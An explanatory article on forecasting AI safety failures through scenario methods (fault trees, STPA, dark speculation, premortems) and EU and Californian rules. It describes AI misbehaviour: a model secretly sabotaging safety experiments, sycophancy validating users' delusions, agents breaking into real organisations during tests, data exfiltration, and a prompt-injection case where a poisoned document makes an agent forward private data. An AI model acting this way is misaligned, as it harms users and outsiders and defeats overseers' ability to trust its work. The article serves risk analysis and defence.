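# Forecasting AI safety failures with scenarios, and how developers can prepare for them

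## What a failure scenario is and why developers write them

Forecasting AI safety failures means writing down specific ways an AI system, or the company that builds it, could cause harm, and estimating how likely and how bad each would be. Developers of advanced AI use the results to decide what to test, which safeguards to build first and whether a system is ready for release. The method comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's engineers broke the failure of a reactor into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined these into an estimate for the whole accident.

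AI developers need something similar because they can't prepare equally for everything. An AI agent is software in which an AI model uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. It might delete the wrong files, leak a password, write code with a security hole or help a criminal, and an engineer who spends a month on one of these problems can't spend it on the others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that in product safety generally, ranking risks is partly a way of deciding where limited resources go. It also reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems, which leaves those organisations without a set of misuse risks to rank.

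AI developers also lack the kind of data that a fire insurer can get by counting houses and fires, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They add that developers can't work from a blueprint either, because training fits billions of internal numbers to data and nobody designs the parts one by one. Watching a model in the laboratory gives developers only limited evidence about how it will behave elsewhere.

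Suppose a developer is three months from releasing an agent that writes code and does research. Its safety team runs some of the tests, and an outside contractor runs the rest on the contractor's own machines. The safety team has eight people (all figures for this company are illustrative) and can properly work through perhaps only six failures before the release.

### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer holds a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and the damage $x_i$ that would follow, and the risk is the whole table:

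$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

A failure scenario describes something that can happen in enough detail for people to estimate its likelihood and severity. For example, a contractor leaves a test machine connected to the internet, and the agent mistakes a real company's server for part of the exercise and breaks into it. "The agent does something harmful" is too vague for anyone to put a probability on it. A scenario runs from a first cause to a harm, and the chain of steps in between is its pathway. Likelihood is the probability that the scenario occurs within a stated period. The period matters because a 1% chance per week is a much larger risk than a 1% chance per year. Severity is how much harm follows if the scenario occurs.

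Here are two scenarios for the invented developer. All the figures are illustrative.

| Failure scenario | Likelihood in the first year | Severity | Expected loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a customer's files during routine coding | 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 | High: logs from a long pilot |
| The agent breaks into an outside company's server during a contractor's test | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | Low: three engineers' guesses |

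Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by severity, and a textbook page from TU Delft, *Definition of Risk*, gives it in units such as euros per year. It is a quick way to put a long list in rough order. But the two rows have the same expected loss, and almost nobody running the company would treat them as equal. The developer can pay for lost files out of its budget. A $10 million break-in might put it out of business, and much of the harm would fall on a company that never agreed to take part in a test. This is why Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" a misleading definition and prefer "probability and consequence". For every possible amount, they would rather see the chance of losing at least that much. For the invented developer, that chance is 1% for $10 million or more and, if the two failures are independent, about 50.5% for $200,000 or more. They also allow for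 separate kinds of damage, such as deaths and lost property, which a single sum of money would combine.

The last column of the table needs more explanation. Kaplan and Garrick remark that whenever an analyst presents such figures, somebody asks how confident the analyst is in them. The question sounds confused, because for them a probability is already a degree of belief. An analyst who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as sure of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. To make sense of the question, Kaplan and Garrick imagine undertaking the same project many times and counting how often the scenario occurs. Nobody knows that frequency, so the analyst assigns probabilities to its possible values. The invented developer's pilot logs might support any frequency from 45% to 55% for the deleted files, while its engineers could defend anything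 from 0.1% to 3% for the break-in. Confidence, in this sense, is how good the evidence behind an estimate is. It is separate from likelihood, because a team can have excellent evidence that something is unlikely.

Kaplan and Garrick argue that when data is scarce, an analyst should give a probability rather than leave the number out, because statistics is for handling data and probability is for handling the lack of it. That seems right, but readers will treat a guessed 1% the same as one calculated from observed cases unless the author states the confidence next to the number.

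Critics of the Reactor Safety Study made a harder complaint, that the list of possible accidents is endless and any finished analysis must therefore be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding an "other" row for the scenarios nobody has thought of and estimating its probability like the rest. There is always some evidence for that estimate, because nothing in the row has happened yet, and the evidence gets stronger with more operating experience. If an unlisted failure happens on average once in ten years of operation, the chance of a hundred reactor-years passing without it is about 1 in 22,000 ($e^{-10}$), so a clean record of that length practically rules out a failure that frequent. The chance of a new agent running for three months without it is 97.5%. The "other" row should therefore get far more weight for a new AI agent than for a mature reactor design, and each new model version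 makes earlier operating experience count for less.

### Predictions, plans and risk models

The word "scenario" also appears in a rather different kind of work, and readers can easily confuse predicting one future, planning across several, and modelling the risk of a defined event.

A forecaster who predicts one future, for instance by naming the year AI systems will reach some level of ability, usually starts from a base rate, the frequency of an event in a set of similar cases. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, argues that many questions about catastrophic AI risk have no such set, since humanity has never been through the arrival of transformative AI. The group also cites a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute had subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) debate such risks for months, after which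 their estimates on AI still had not converged.

Scenario planners ask how a strategy would fare in several possible futures rather than trying to predict a single one. For them, a scenario is a state of the world. Combining three guesses about when human-level AI arrives with three guesses about how hard it is to make safe gives nine worlds in which to test a plan. The number of worlds grows quickly with more variables. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues whose 14 variables allow 15,116,544 combinations, which the researchers reduced to four using an expert survey and a clustering method.

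Risk modellers start from a particular harm. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as a combination of scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches likelihood and severity to those steps. They argue that neither is much use alone, because estimates without scenarios leave unnoticed gaps, and a manager who has only scenarios can't tell which of two fixes to fund. When the pathway includes someone who intends harm, the work is usually called threat modelling, which Touzet and colleagues treat as a branch of risk modelling.

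For the invented developer, "Will a rival ship a similar agent before June?" is a prediction question, and "Would our safety plan survive if it did?" is a planning question. Developers write failure scenarios to answer risk modelling questions, such as "How could the contractor's tests harm an outside company this year, and how likely is that?"

The activities inform one another. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning partly as a way to find out which questions are worth forecasting, and a risk model needs a forecast of how likely each step is. The poor record of AI forecasting is therefore a problem for risk modellers too. They have an advantage, though, because the steps of a failure scenario are often small and close at hand, and staff can observe some of them directly, such as whether the contractor checks the network settings before each test.

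### Failures of the system and failures of the developer

Kaplan and Garrick separate a hazard, which is a source of danger, from the risk that it will actually do damage. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, and crossing it in a liner is not. They write this, loosely, as

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{hazard}}{\text{safeguards}}$$

A model that can break into servers is a hazard in the same way. Touzet and colleagues complain that published risk estimates for AI mostly stop at measuring what a model can do, when capability is only an input to the risk. Whether the capability hurts anybody depends largely on what the developer does.

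A scenario can begin with a failure of the system or of the developer. The system fails when the agent misreads an instruction, invents a test result or acts on aims its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. The developer fails when nobody builds a safeguard, a contractor misconfigures a test or a manager ignores a warning. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard in the fraction above, because a driver who knows about the hole around the corner is in less danger from it, so a company that ignores a warning loses a safeguard it already had.

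Many serious scenarios, including the contractor's test, contain both sorts of failure. Cutting the internet connection would have kept the agent's mistake on the test machine, and the open connection would have hurt nobody that day if the agent had recognised that the server was real. A team that files this scenario under "dangerous model" will probably look for a fix in the model's training and miss a network setting that someone could change in an afternoon. Some classifications guard against this. Convergence Analysis cites one by Hendrycks and colleagues that separates "organizational risks" from malicious use, competitive races and rogue AI.

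### What the law asks for

Since 2025 some developers have also had legal reasons to write failure scenarios. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly those that could do significant harm across the EU market. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its chapter on safety and security.

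Under Measure 2.2 of that chapter, signatories develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk they have identified. Under Measure 3.3 they build on those scenarios to model the risk, using methods that are at least "state of the art", and under Measure 3.4 they estimate the probability and severity of harm. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, which they may give as a range of dates or a probability distribution. Samwald and colleagues list failures of the developer, such as weak human oversight and poor infrastructure security, among the sources of risk, along with the model's abilities and tendencies.

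The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) officially listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not on the list. According to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the underlying rules applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market.

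California took a lighter approach with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, with an effective date of 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins describes its core as a published framework in which a developer explains how it identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report before making a new frontier model available (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and they must report critical safety incidents. The law bears directly on failure scenarios because large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (legislative digest in CalMatters, *SB 53*,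 2025). An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement. Analysts for a California Assembly committee called the approach "very light-touch".

Neither the EU code nor the Californian law specifies how developers should do the work. Samwald and colleagues define a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise", which is close to circular. They define "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what providers already accept as best practice, but they don't name any modelling method that qualifies. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, find no consensus on which methods would qualify. They think developers can't simply copy the nuclear industry, because reactor engineers can specify and bound the ways a plant fails,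 and nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose system in open-ended environments.

It is reasonable to argue for leaving the method open. Samwald and colleagues describe choosing effective safety methods as an evolving challenge, and a technique written into the rules in 2025 might already look poor. But regulators may then receive estimates they can't compare. The formats Samwald and colleagues give as examples include a grid with percentages and euros and a grid with labels such as "unlikely" and "high". The invented developer could describe the contractor's break-in either way, and a reader of the second version couldn't tell whether "unlikely" meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

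## Listing the ways a system or developer could fail

The EU and Californian rules let developers choose how to answer Kaplan and Garrick's opening question, "What can happen?" Most seem to bring people together and ask them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and found mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

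A workshop can produce a good list of possible failures, but the list depends on who attended and what they had been reading, so nobody can tell from the list what is missing. Engineers in older industries use procedures in which a person goes through a system in a fixed order and writes something down at each step. These procedures also miss failures, but more predictably, so a team can choose another procedure to cover the gap.

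### Backward from a harm, forward from a first event

To build a fault tree, an engineer writes a harm at the top of a page and works out what must be true for it to happen. The engineer joins conditions with AND if all of them must hold, or with OR if any one would be enough. The engineer then breaks down each condition in the same way until reaching events that someone can check directly, such as a network setting.

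Take the harm "the agent damages an outside company's server during a test". Three conditions must hold together: the agent can reach the server, it attacks the server, and nobody stops it in time ($s$). It can reach the server if the contractor leaves the internet connection open ($c_1$) or if the test network allows software downloads and the agent gets out that way ($c_2$). It attacks if it mistakes the server for part of the exercise ($m_1$) or if it knows the server is real and attacks anyway to finish its task ($m_2$). In symbols, with $\land$ for AND and $\lor$ for OR:

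$$T = (c_1 \lor c_2) \land (m_1 \lor m_2) \land s$$

Multiplying this out gives four combinations of three events, such as an open connection, a mistaken agent and nobody watching. Engineers call each combination a minimal cut set, meaning that its events are together enough to cause the harm, but not if any one is removed. The event $s$ is in all four sets, so a person who watches every test and can halt it in time blocks every route in the tree, while closing the internet connection blocks only two. Fault trees are good for finding events that many routes share and single events that can cause the harm alone, but they don't help with a harm that nobody thought to write at the top.

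An event tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with a first event, such as the open connection, and traces what could happen next, adding a fork wherever things could go either way. Here the first fork is whether the contractor's check before the test catches the open connection. If it doesn't, the second is whether the agent strays outside the exercise, and if it does, the third is whether anyone notices before it does damage. These forks lead to four endings. One is a near miss, in which the check fails but the agent happens to stay inside the exercise. Nobody is hurt, but nobody learns that the connection was open, so the same machine will probably be online for the next test. An analyst can later assign a probability to each fork. The weakness of an event tree is that it leaves out failures that start with a different event.

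*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends working both forward from a system's features and backward from possible harms, using the backward analysis to check whether the forward one is complete. In one of its examples, an attacker slips a document into the collection that an AI agent consults. The agent later recalls the document while handling an ordinary request, follows instructions hidden in it and forwards private data to a stranger. Someone working forward from "the agent takes in outside documents" is much more likely to find this route than someone working backward from "private data leaks", who might stop at stolen passwords.

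Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that trees suit AI less well than they suit a power grid. An engineer can look up the failure rates of a grid's generators, lines and breakers and combine them. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, its behaviour can change whenever the developer retrains it, and a capable agent may find a path to failure that nobody included in the tree.

This is a good objection to drawing a fault tree of the model's internals. It matters less for the tree above, which mostly concerns a contractor, a network and a person watching a screen. A reasonable compromise is to treat the model as a single component that might do any of several things, and to draw the tree for the system around it.

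### When every part works

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists every part of a system or every step of a process. For each one, the engineer writes down how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what effects it would have and how anyone would notice.

Suppose one of the invented developer's safeguards is a filter that detects users in a mental health crisis and changes how the model answers them. The filter could crash, miss a crisis or flag a harmless chat. The company might also never have connected it to one of its products. The engineer struggles to say how anyone would notice this last failure, since a filter that never runs produces no error messages.

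Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) covers individual parts thoroughly. But because engineers using it consider one failure at a time, they tend to miss harms that occur only when two modest failures happen together. An FMEA table also has no obvious row for an accident in which every part does what its designers intended.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, deals with that kind of accident. Its users treat an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or program that should have kept the system within safe limits gave a bad command or none at all. Mylius describes four stages. First, the analyst lists the losses that the people involved want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, including people, teams and software, with arrows for commands and feedback. Third, the analyst considers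 four ways in which each command could be unsafe. Fourth, the analyst works out why somebody might give the command in that way or fail to give it.

Here is the third of those stages for two of the invented developer's commands.

| How the command becomes unsafe | "Stop the test" | "Turn on the crisis filter" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent carries on attacking a real server | A new product launches without the filter |
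| Giving it causes a hazard | Cutting the power destroys the logs that the victim needs | The filter blocks a user who is trying to find a helpline |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Staff wait for the test results first | Staff turn it on weeks after launch |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | Testing resumes before anyone finds the cause | An engineer turns it off to fix a bug and forgets about it |

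In an example from Mylius, a company's security staff detect that an AI agent has tried to send confidential code outside the company, but they put off shutting it down. The shutdown would work, but the company wants its research finished, and the staff believe that closer monitoring will be enough and lack the authority to overrule the research managers. An engineer doing FMEA on the monitoring software would find nothing wrong with it. A fault tree could include the delay, but only if somebody thought to put "managers want the results" under "nobody stops it in time".

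The evidence that STPA works better than other methods is fairly thin. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in its online services. Google judged that doing the analysis earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging for such a small effort, but Google made the judgement in hindsight, and the services were not frontier AI.

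In his demonstration of STPA, Mylius finds causes that an earlier safety argument for the same system left out. He notes that the earlier argument was never meant to be exhaustive, and he doesn't claim that STPA is the only way to find such causes. He also starts with hazards from an existing threat model, so the demonstration shows how an analyst can explain known hazards but little about how to discover new ones.

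His analysis covers only the period when the system is in use. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) presents PHASE, a version of STPA for AI that analysts can also use to look for sources of harm during development. This matters for the invented developer because a change in training can cause harm months later, even if no one gives a bad command at that time.

Larger diagrams take more work. A company with 24 commands has 96 boxes to fill in before it starts on causes. Mylius suggests starting with the losses that matter most, and a team of eight would probably have to, perhaps covering only the commands for starting and stopping tests, changing the training and releasing a product.

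### Finding places to start

Each of these procedures needs something to begin with, whether a harm, a first event, a list of parts or a list of losses. Wisakanto and colleagues offer a way to generate starting points. They sort the features of an AI system and its surroundings into four categories:

- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as planning or writing code.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows, such as how networks are secured.
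- **Affordances** are the inputs, tools, permissions and connections through which it can act.
- **Impact domains** are where harm would land: on individuals, society or the natural world.

Each category divides further, down to individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues give examples of these hazards and expect assessors to add others that fit their own system.

The assessors then work through the features in three ways. In bottleneck analysis, they hold all but one feature fixed and imagine that one at the highest level plausible for the system. For the invented developer's agent, they might keep its skills and knowledge the same but imagine it with unrestricted internet access. Reading company files and running code on a test machine are fairly safe only while that machine is offline.

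In competence-incompetence analysis, assessors look for harm from what a system does well and from what it does badly. An agent could cause harm through incompetence by deleting the wrong files, or through competence by helping a burglar into a bank's network. The agent in the contractor's test shows both, since it misunderstands where the exercise ends and then skilfully breaks into the server. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competent systems to cause the larger harms, and they point out that standard measures such as accuracy mostly catch incompetence. Their point about testing seems right, but they support their expectation about larger harms with an argument about where AI is heading rather than a count of past harms.

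Lastly, the assessors look at how features combine. Reasoning ability, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a system may be tolerable separately but dangerous together. Forty features make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend examining pairs and relying on known or imagined threats for larger groups. They say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, and accept that covering so much ground makes the analysis of any single pathway shallower.

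Scenario planners face the same problem when they combine strategic variables to make possible worlds. Ten variables with five values each give $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ combinations. A person who spent one minute on each, without a break, would need more than 18 years.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, narrowed down their roughly 15 million combinations partly by cross-consistency assessment, in which analysts compare values two at a time and remove pairs that can't logically occur together. Ten variables with five values each form 45 pairs of variables, with 25 pairs of values in each, so analysts make 1,125 comparisons. At a minute each, that takes less than 19 hours. Removing one pair of values eliminates $5^8 = 390{,}625$ combinations, or 4% of the total for ten such variables.

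The method is safe only if analysts remove only combinations that really are contradictory. For example, "the test network is isolated" and "the agent reaches an outside server" can both be true if "isolated" only means that the contractor said so. A tired analyst would cross out that pair as a contradiction and lose one of the invented developer's most important scenarios. The combinations also describe only situations, so someone still has to write the pathway from a first cause to a harm.

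A small grid may be more useful to a developer than a large one. Suppose a developer sells its model through five products and has six safeguards. A grid showing which safeguards cover which products would have 30 boxes. The safety team spends two days asking around to fill in the column for the newest product, because nobody is responsible for knowing which safeguards cover it. A gap in that product's safeguards could easily last for months.

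### Failures nobody has seen

People tend to list the failures they remember. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. A developer whose incident log contains only deleted files and buggy code is likely to list those and miss worse failures that haven't happened yet.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this problem. They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. They use "dark speculation" to mean deliberately imagining catastrophes from the last category before they happen. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Another group, of insurance underwriters or people with similar skills, estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost.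 The organisers add the result to their overall estimate of the risk, and the writers begin another story.

The scenarios have to be very specific. Carpenter and colleagues base their approach on an exercise under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The exercise gives the street corner, the time of day, the size of the explosion and the wind direction. No such attack has ever happened, but these details let an insurer look up which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area. A scenario that said only "terrorists attack a city" would be of little use for estimating losses.

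Carpenter and colleagues also want stories with at least one turning point, where a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the catastrophe. Without one, developers can't tell from the story where to put a safeguard.

They describe the losses with a standard formula from insurance, the compound Poisson process:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

The total loss up to time $t$ is the sum of the losses $Z_i$ from the $N(t)$ events that have happened by then. Events arrive at random at a constant average rate $\lambda$. In the simple version, the losses are independent of one another and of the number of events, and all come from the same probability distribution. If the average loss per event is $\xi$, the expected total is $\lambda t \xi$.

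For the invented developer's $10 million break-in, the yearly loss has a standard deviation of $1 million, ten times the expected loss of $100,000 (illustrative figures), because the loss is zero in almost every year and very large in the rest. Using the formula also requires some idea of how large the $Z_i$ might be, and therefore of what could go wrong, which the scenarios are meant to provide.

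Carpenter and colleagues then calculate how much an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the yearly loss. If the analyst notices a given kind of imaginable catastrophe with probability $\pi$, the estimate will be too low by $(1-\pi)\lambda\xi$ on average. If $\pi$ is 0.2, the invented developer overlooks $80,000 of the $100,000.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation treats the speculators' own estimate as correct and the model assumes that nobody who skips the exercise can do better. If the speculators wildly overestimate the likelihood of a far-fetched story, an analyst who ignores it will still count as biased under this formula.

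Carpenter and colleagues worry that alarming scenarios could overstate a risk and lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology. This is why the people who write scenarios are kept independent of the underwriters who price them. Someone who has spent a month making every step of a disaster plausible is badly placed to judge whether it will happen. An underwriter who had no part in writing the scenario can treat it sceptically and give it a frequency close to zero.

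The argument is persuasive, but Carpenter and colleagues assume the independence in their model without testing it. They also assume that underwriters get better at correcting a story as it gets more exaggerated, but real underwriters might find a vivid story as frightening as its writers do. Still, the precaution takes a company almost no effort. Two people can write the scenario and two others can estimate it, without hearing what number the writers had in mind.

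Some other weaknesses are harder to fix. Attacks often come in clusters after someone discovers a new technique, which breaks the assumption of a constant rate. Writers may favor dramatic events or ones they already understand. If a misaligned model had information about which harmful actions its overseers had imagined, it might take a different one, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private.

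They also admit that people who speculate a lot may become overconfident and underestimate what they haven't imagined. A developer shouldn't lower its estimate for the "other" row in its table just because it has listed more specific failures.

### The premortem

A premortem is a much easier way to get people to imagine failures. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The project leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have read them all, and the team looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

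Part of the appeal of a premortem is that participants are expected to find problems, whereas a person who keeps raising them in an ordinary review can look disloyal.

Klein supports the method with experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, published in 1989 as *Back to the Future*. The researchers asked people to explain events, and varied whether the events were past or future and whether they were certain or uncertain. People gave more reasons, and more specific ones, for events they took to be certain, while placing an event in the past had little effect. Klein's summary is that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for it by 30%. This claims more than the experiments support, because the researchers measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct.

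Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later asked people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic at a university. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways. This loss of confidence is an improvement only if they had been too confident before.

There is some evidence that a premortem gets people to list more reasons for failure and trust their plans less, which may be enough to justify a one-hour meeting. But neither set of experiments tested whether teams that use it foresee the failures that later happen to them, so a long list of reasons doesn't show that a team has found the right ones.

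### Six scenarios for the invented developer

Suppose the safety team spends two weeks on these methods and ends up with 43 entries, including a few from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. The team merges entries that share a pathway and sends back any that lack a first cause or a harm. It hands the problem of deleted customer files to the product engineers, who already have good logs from the pilot. It then chooses six scenarios from the remaining entries, each with a different first cause, so that it doesn't spend its three months studying the same problem repeatedly.

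Scenario A comes from the fault tree and the event tree. The team found B while doing FMEA and again when it couldn't fill in the grid of products and safeguards. It found C by considering features of the model in combination, since an intruder needs coding skill, knowledge of computer security and the ability to run tools.

The team identified D in the premortem. The leader told the team to imagine that the release had ended with a user in hospital, and one engineer wrote that the company had trained the model to be agreeable. The team then used an event tree to work forward from that change in training. Every part works as intended in this scenario. Users prefer agreeable answers and the training rewards what users prefer, so the model learns to agree.

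For E, two people wrote a story about something the company had never observed, and gave it to two colleagues to judge. The first draft said only that the model "sabotages safety work", and the colleagues sent it back as too vague. The team reached F by working backward from the harm "strangers run our model without any of our safeguards". This could happen if someone copied the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves.

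The letters are only labels, and the team has not yet ranked anything.

| Scenario | First cause | Pathway to harm | A turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** A supposedly isolated test reaches the internet | A contractor leaves a connection open | The agent takes a real server for part of the exercise, breaks in and damages an outsider's system | Someone checks the connection before the test |
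| **B.** A safeguard is absent from one product for months | Nobody is responsible for connecting the crisis filter to a new product | The product launches, no alarm sounds, and users in crisis get unfiltered answers | Someone tests the filter inside each product |
| **C.** A criminal group uses the model in a major intrusion | The group opens accounts under false names | It splits the attack into harmless-looking tasks, enters a company's network and steals customer records | Someone connects the accounts and closes them |
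| **D.** The model validates vulnerable users' harmful beliefs | A training change rewards answers that users like | The model becomes more agreeable, tells a delusional user that he is right, and he acts on it | Someone tests for excessive agreement before release |
| **E.** The model undermines safety research it is asked to do | Training leaves the model with aims its developers did not intend | It weakens an experiment in ways that are hard to see, and the company relies on the result and releases an unsafe system | Someone repeats the experiment without the model |
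| **F.** Thieves take the model's weights | An attacker gets hold of an employee's login | The attacker copies the weights, removes the model's safety training and passes the model on to others | Someone notices and blocks an unusually large transfer |

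## What is missed when failure is imagined as an attack

Three of the invented developer's six scenarios involve an opponent. Criminals misuse the model in C and steal it in F, and in E the model works against the company. A starts with a contractor's mistake, but the mistake happens during a test in which the agent is told to attack something. Only B, the missing filter, and D, the agreeable model, involve no attack. The team could easily have made all six scenarios attacks, because much of safety testing consists of people playing the opponent.

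Adversarial framing, the habit of imagining failure as an opponent's work, comes in at least three forms. To test for malicious use, a tester poses as a criminal who wants help with a weapon or a break-in, and the developer responds with refusals, filters and account bans. To test for scheming, a researcher gives the model a simulated job and a reason to disobey, then watches whether it secretly works against its employer. In an attack exercise, the developer tells the model to break into a practice target to learn how much damage it could do in the wrong hands. Danger during the exercise itself is easy to overlook if the developer assumes that harm could only come later, once a criminal has the model.

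### Why people look for opponents

Deliberate searches find rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 ordinary conversations. A tester who reads 1,000 random conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it ($1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$), yet a service with a million conversations a day will produce about 100 cases in that time. A tester who sets up the right conditions might see it in an afternoon. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used this approach to catch a model secretly sabotaging an experiment in a simulated laboratory, which random sampling seems unlikely to have found.

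People also argue that a defence which holds against a capable opponent should hold against many accidents. A lock that defeats burglars will also keep out a neighbour who has mistaken the house for his own. To put this more precisely, let $S$ be the set of situations that the developer defends, and let $h(x)$ be the harm in situation $x$. If $H$ is the most harm an opponent can cause anywhere in $S$, then

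$$\mathbb{E}[h(x)] \le \max_{x \in S} h(x) = H$$

for every accidental way of ending up in $S$, because an average can't exceed a maximum. This is a real advantage, since the developer doesn't need to know how likely each accident is.

But the inequality applies only inside $S$, and people who imagine attacks will fill $S$ with things an attacker would touch. The invented developer's alarm on unusually large transfers would catch a thief copying the model's weights, as well as an engineer who accidentally uploads them to the wrong place. But the developer's filter for malicious requests does nothing about scenario D, in which a lonely user has a friendly conversation with a model that agrees with him too much. The argument also assumes that the red team found the true worst case and that the defence is running when the accident happens.

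Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations have no systematic list of misuse either, so this is not an argument that developers think about attacks too much. An incomplete list of attacks is still a problem, but adding more attacks won't produce scenarios B and D.

### A failure with no opponent

Something like scenario D has already happened. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

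OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through. During training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

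OpenAI tested the update before release, but the safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". OpenAI also checked the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It measured hallucination and deception, though more to track progress than to block a release. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

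A better red team playing malicious users would probably not have helped. A tester who asks for a bomb recipe learns only whether the model refuses, which doesn't show how it treats a person who has just decided to stop taking his medication. The trial with a small number of real users didn't help much either, because those users liked the new model. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, so checking whether users liked it was likely to miss the same problems the training missed.

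OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some of them had simply talked to the model and thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. Adversarial framing helps explain why no blocking test covered sycophancy, but not why managers gave too little weight to a warning from people who weren't looking for an attack.

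### Practice targets and real ones

Scenario A has happened too. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, with the earliest cases going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

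These tests had no malicious user, and an agent instructed to attack can do damage without a secret aim if its test environment is connected to the real internet. The mistake was in the test setup. Red teaming could have found it if someone had attacked the setup and tried to get out, but teams usually red-team the model inside the setup rather than the setup itself.

The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. This is sensible because the same break-in could come from a wrong network setting or from an agent that knows it is breaking the rules, and the two need different fixes.

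### The attack on Hugging Face

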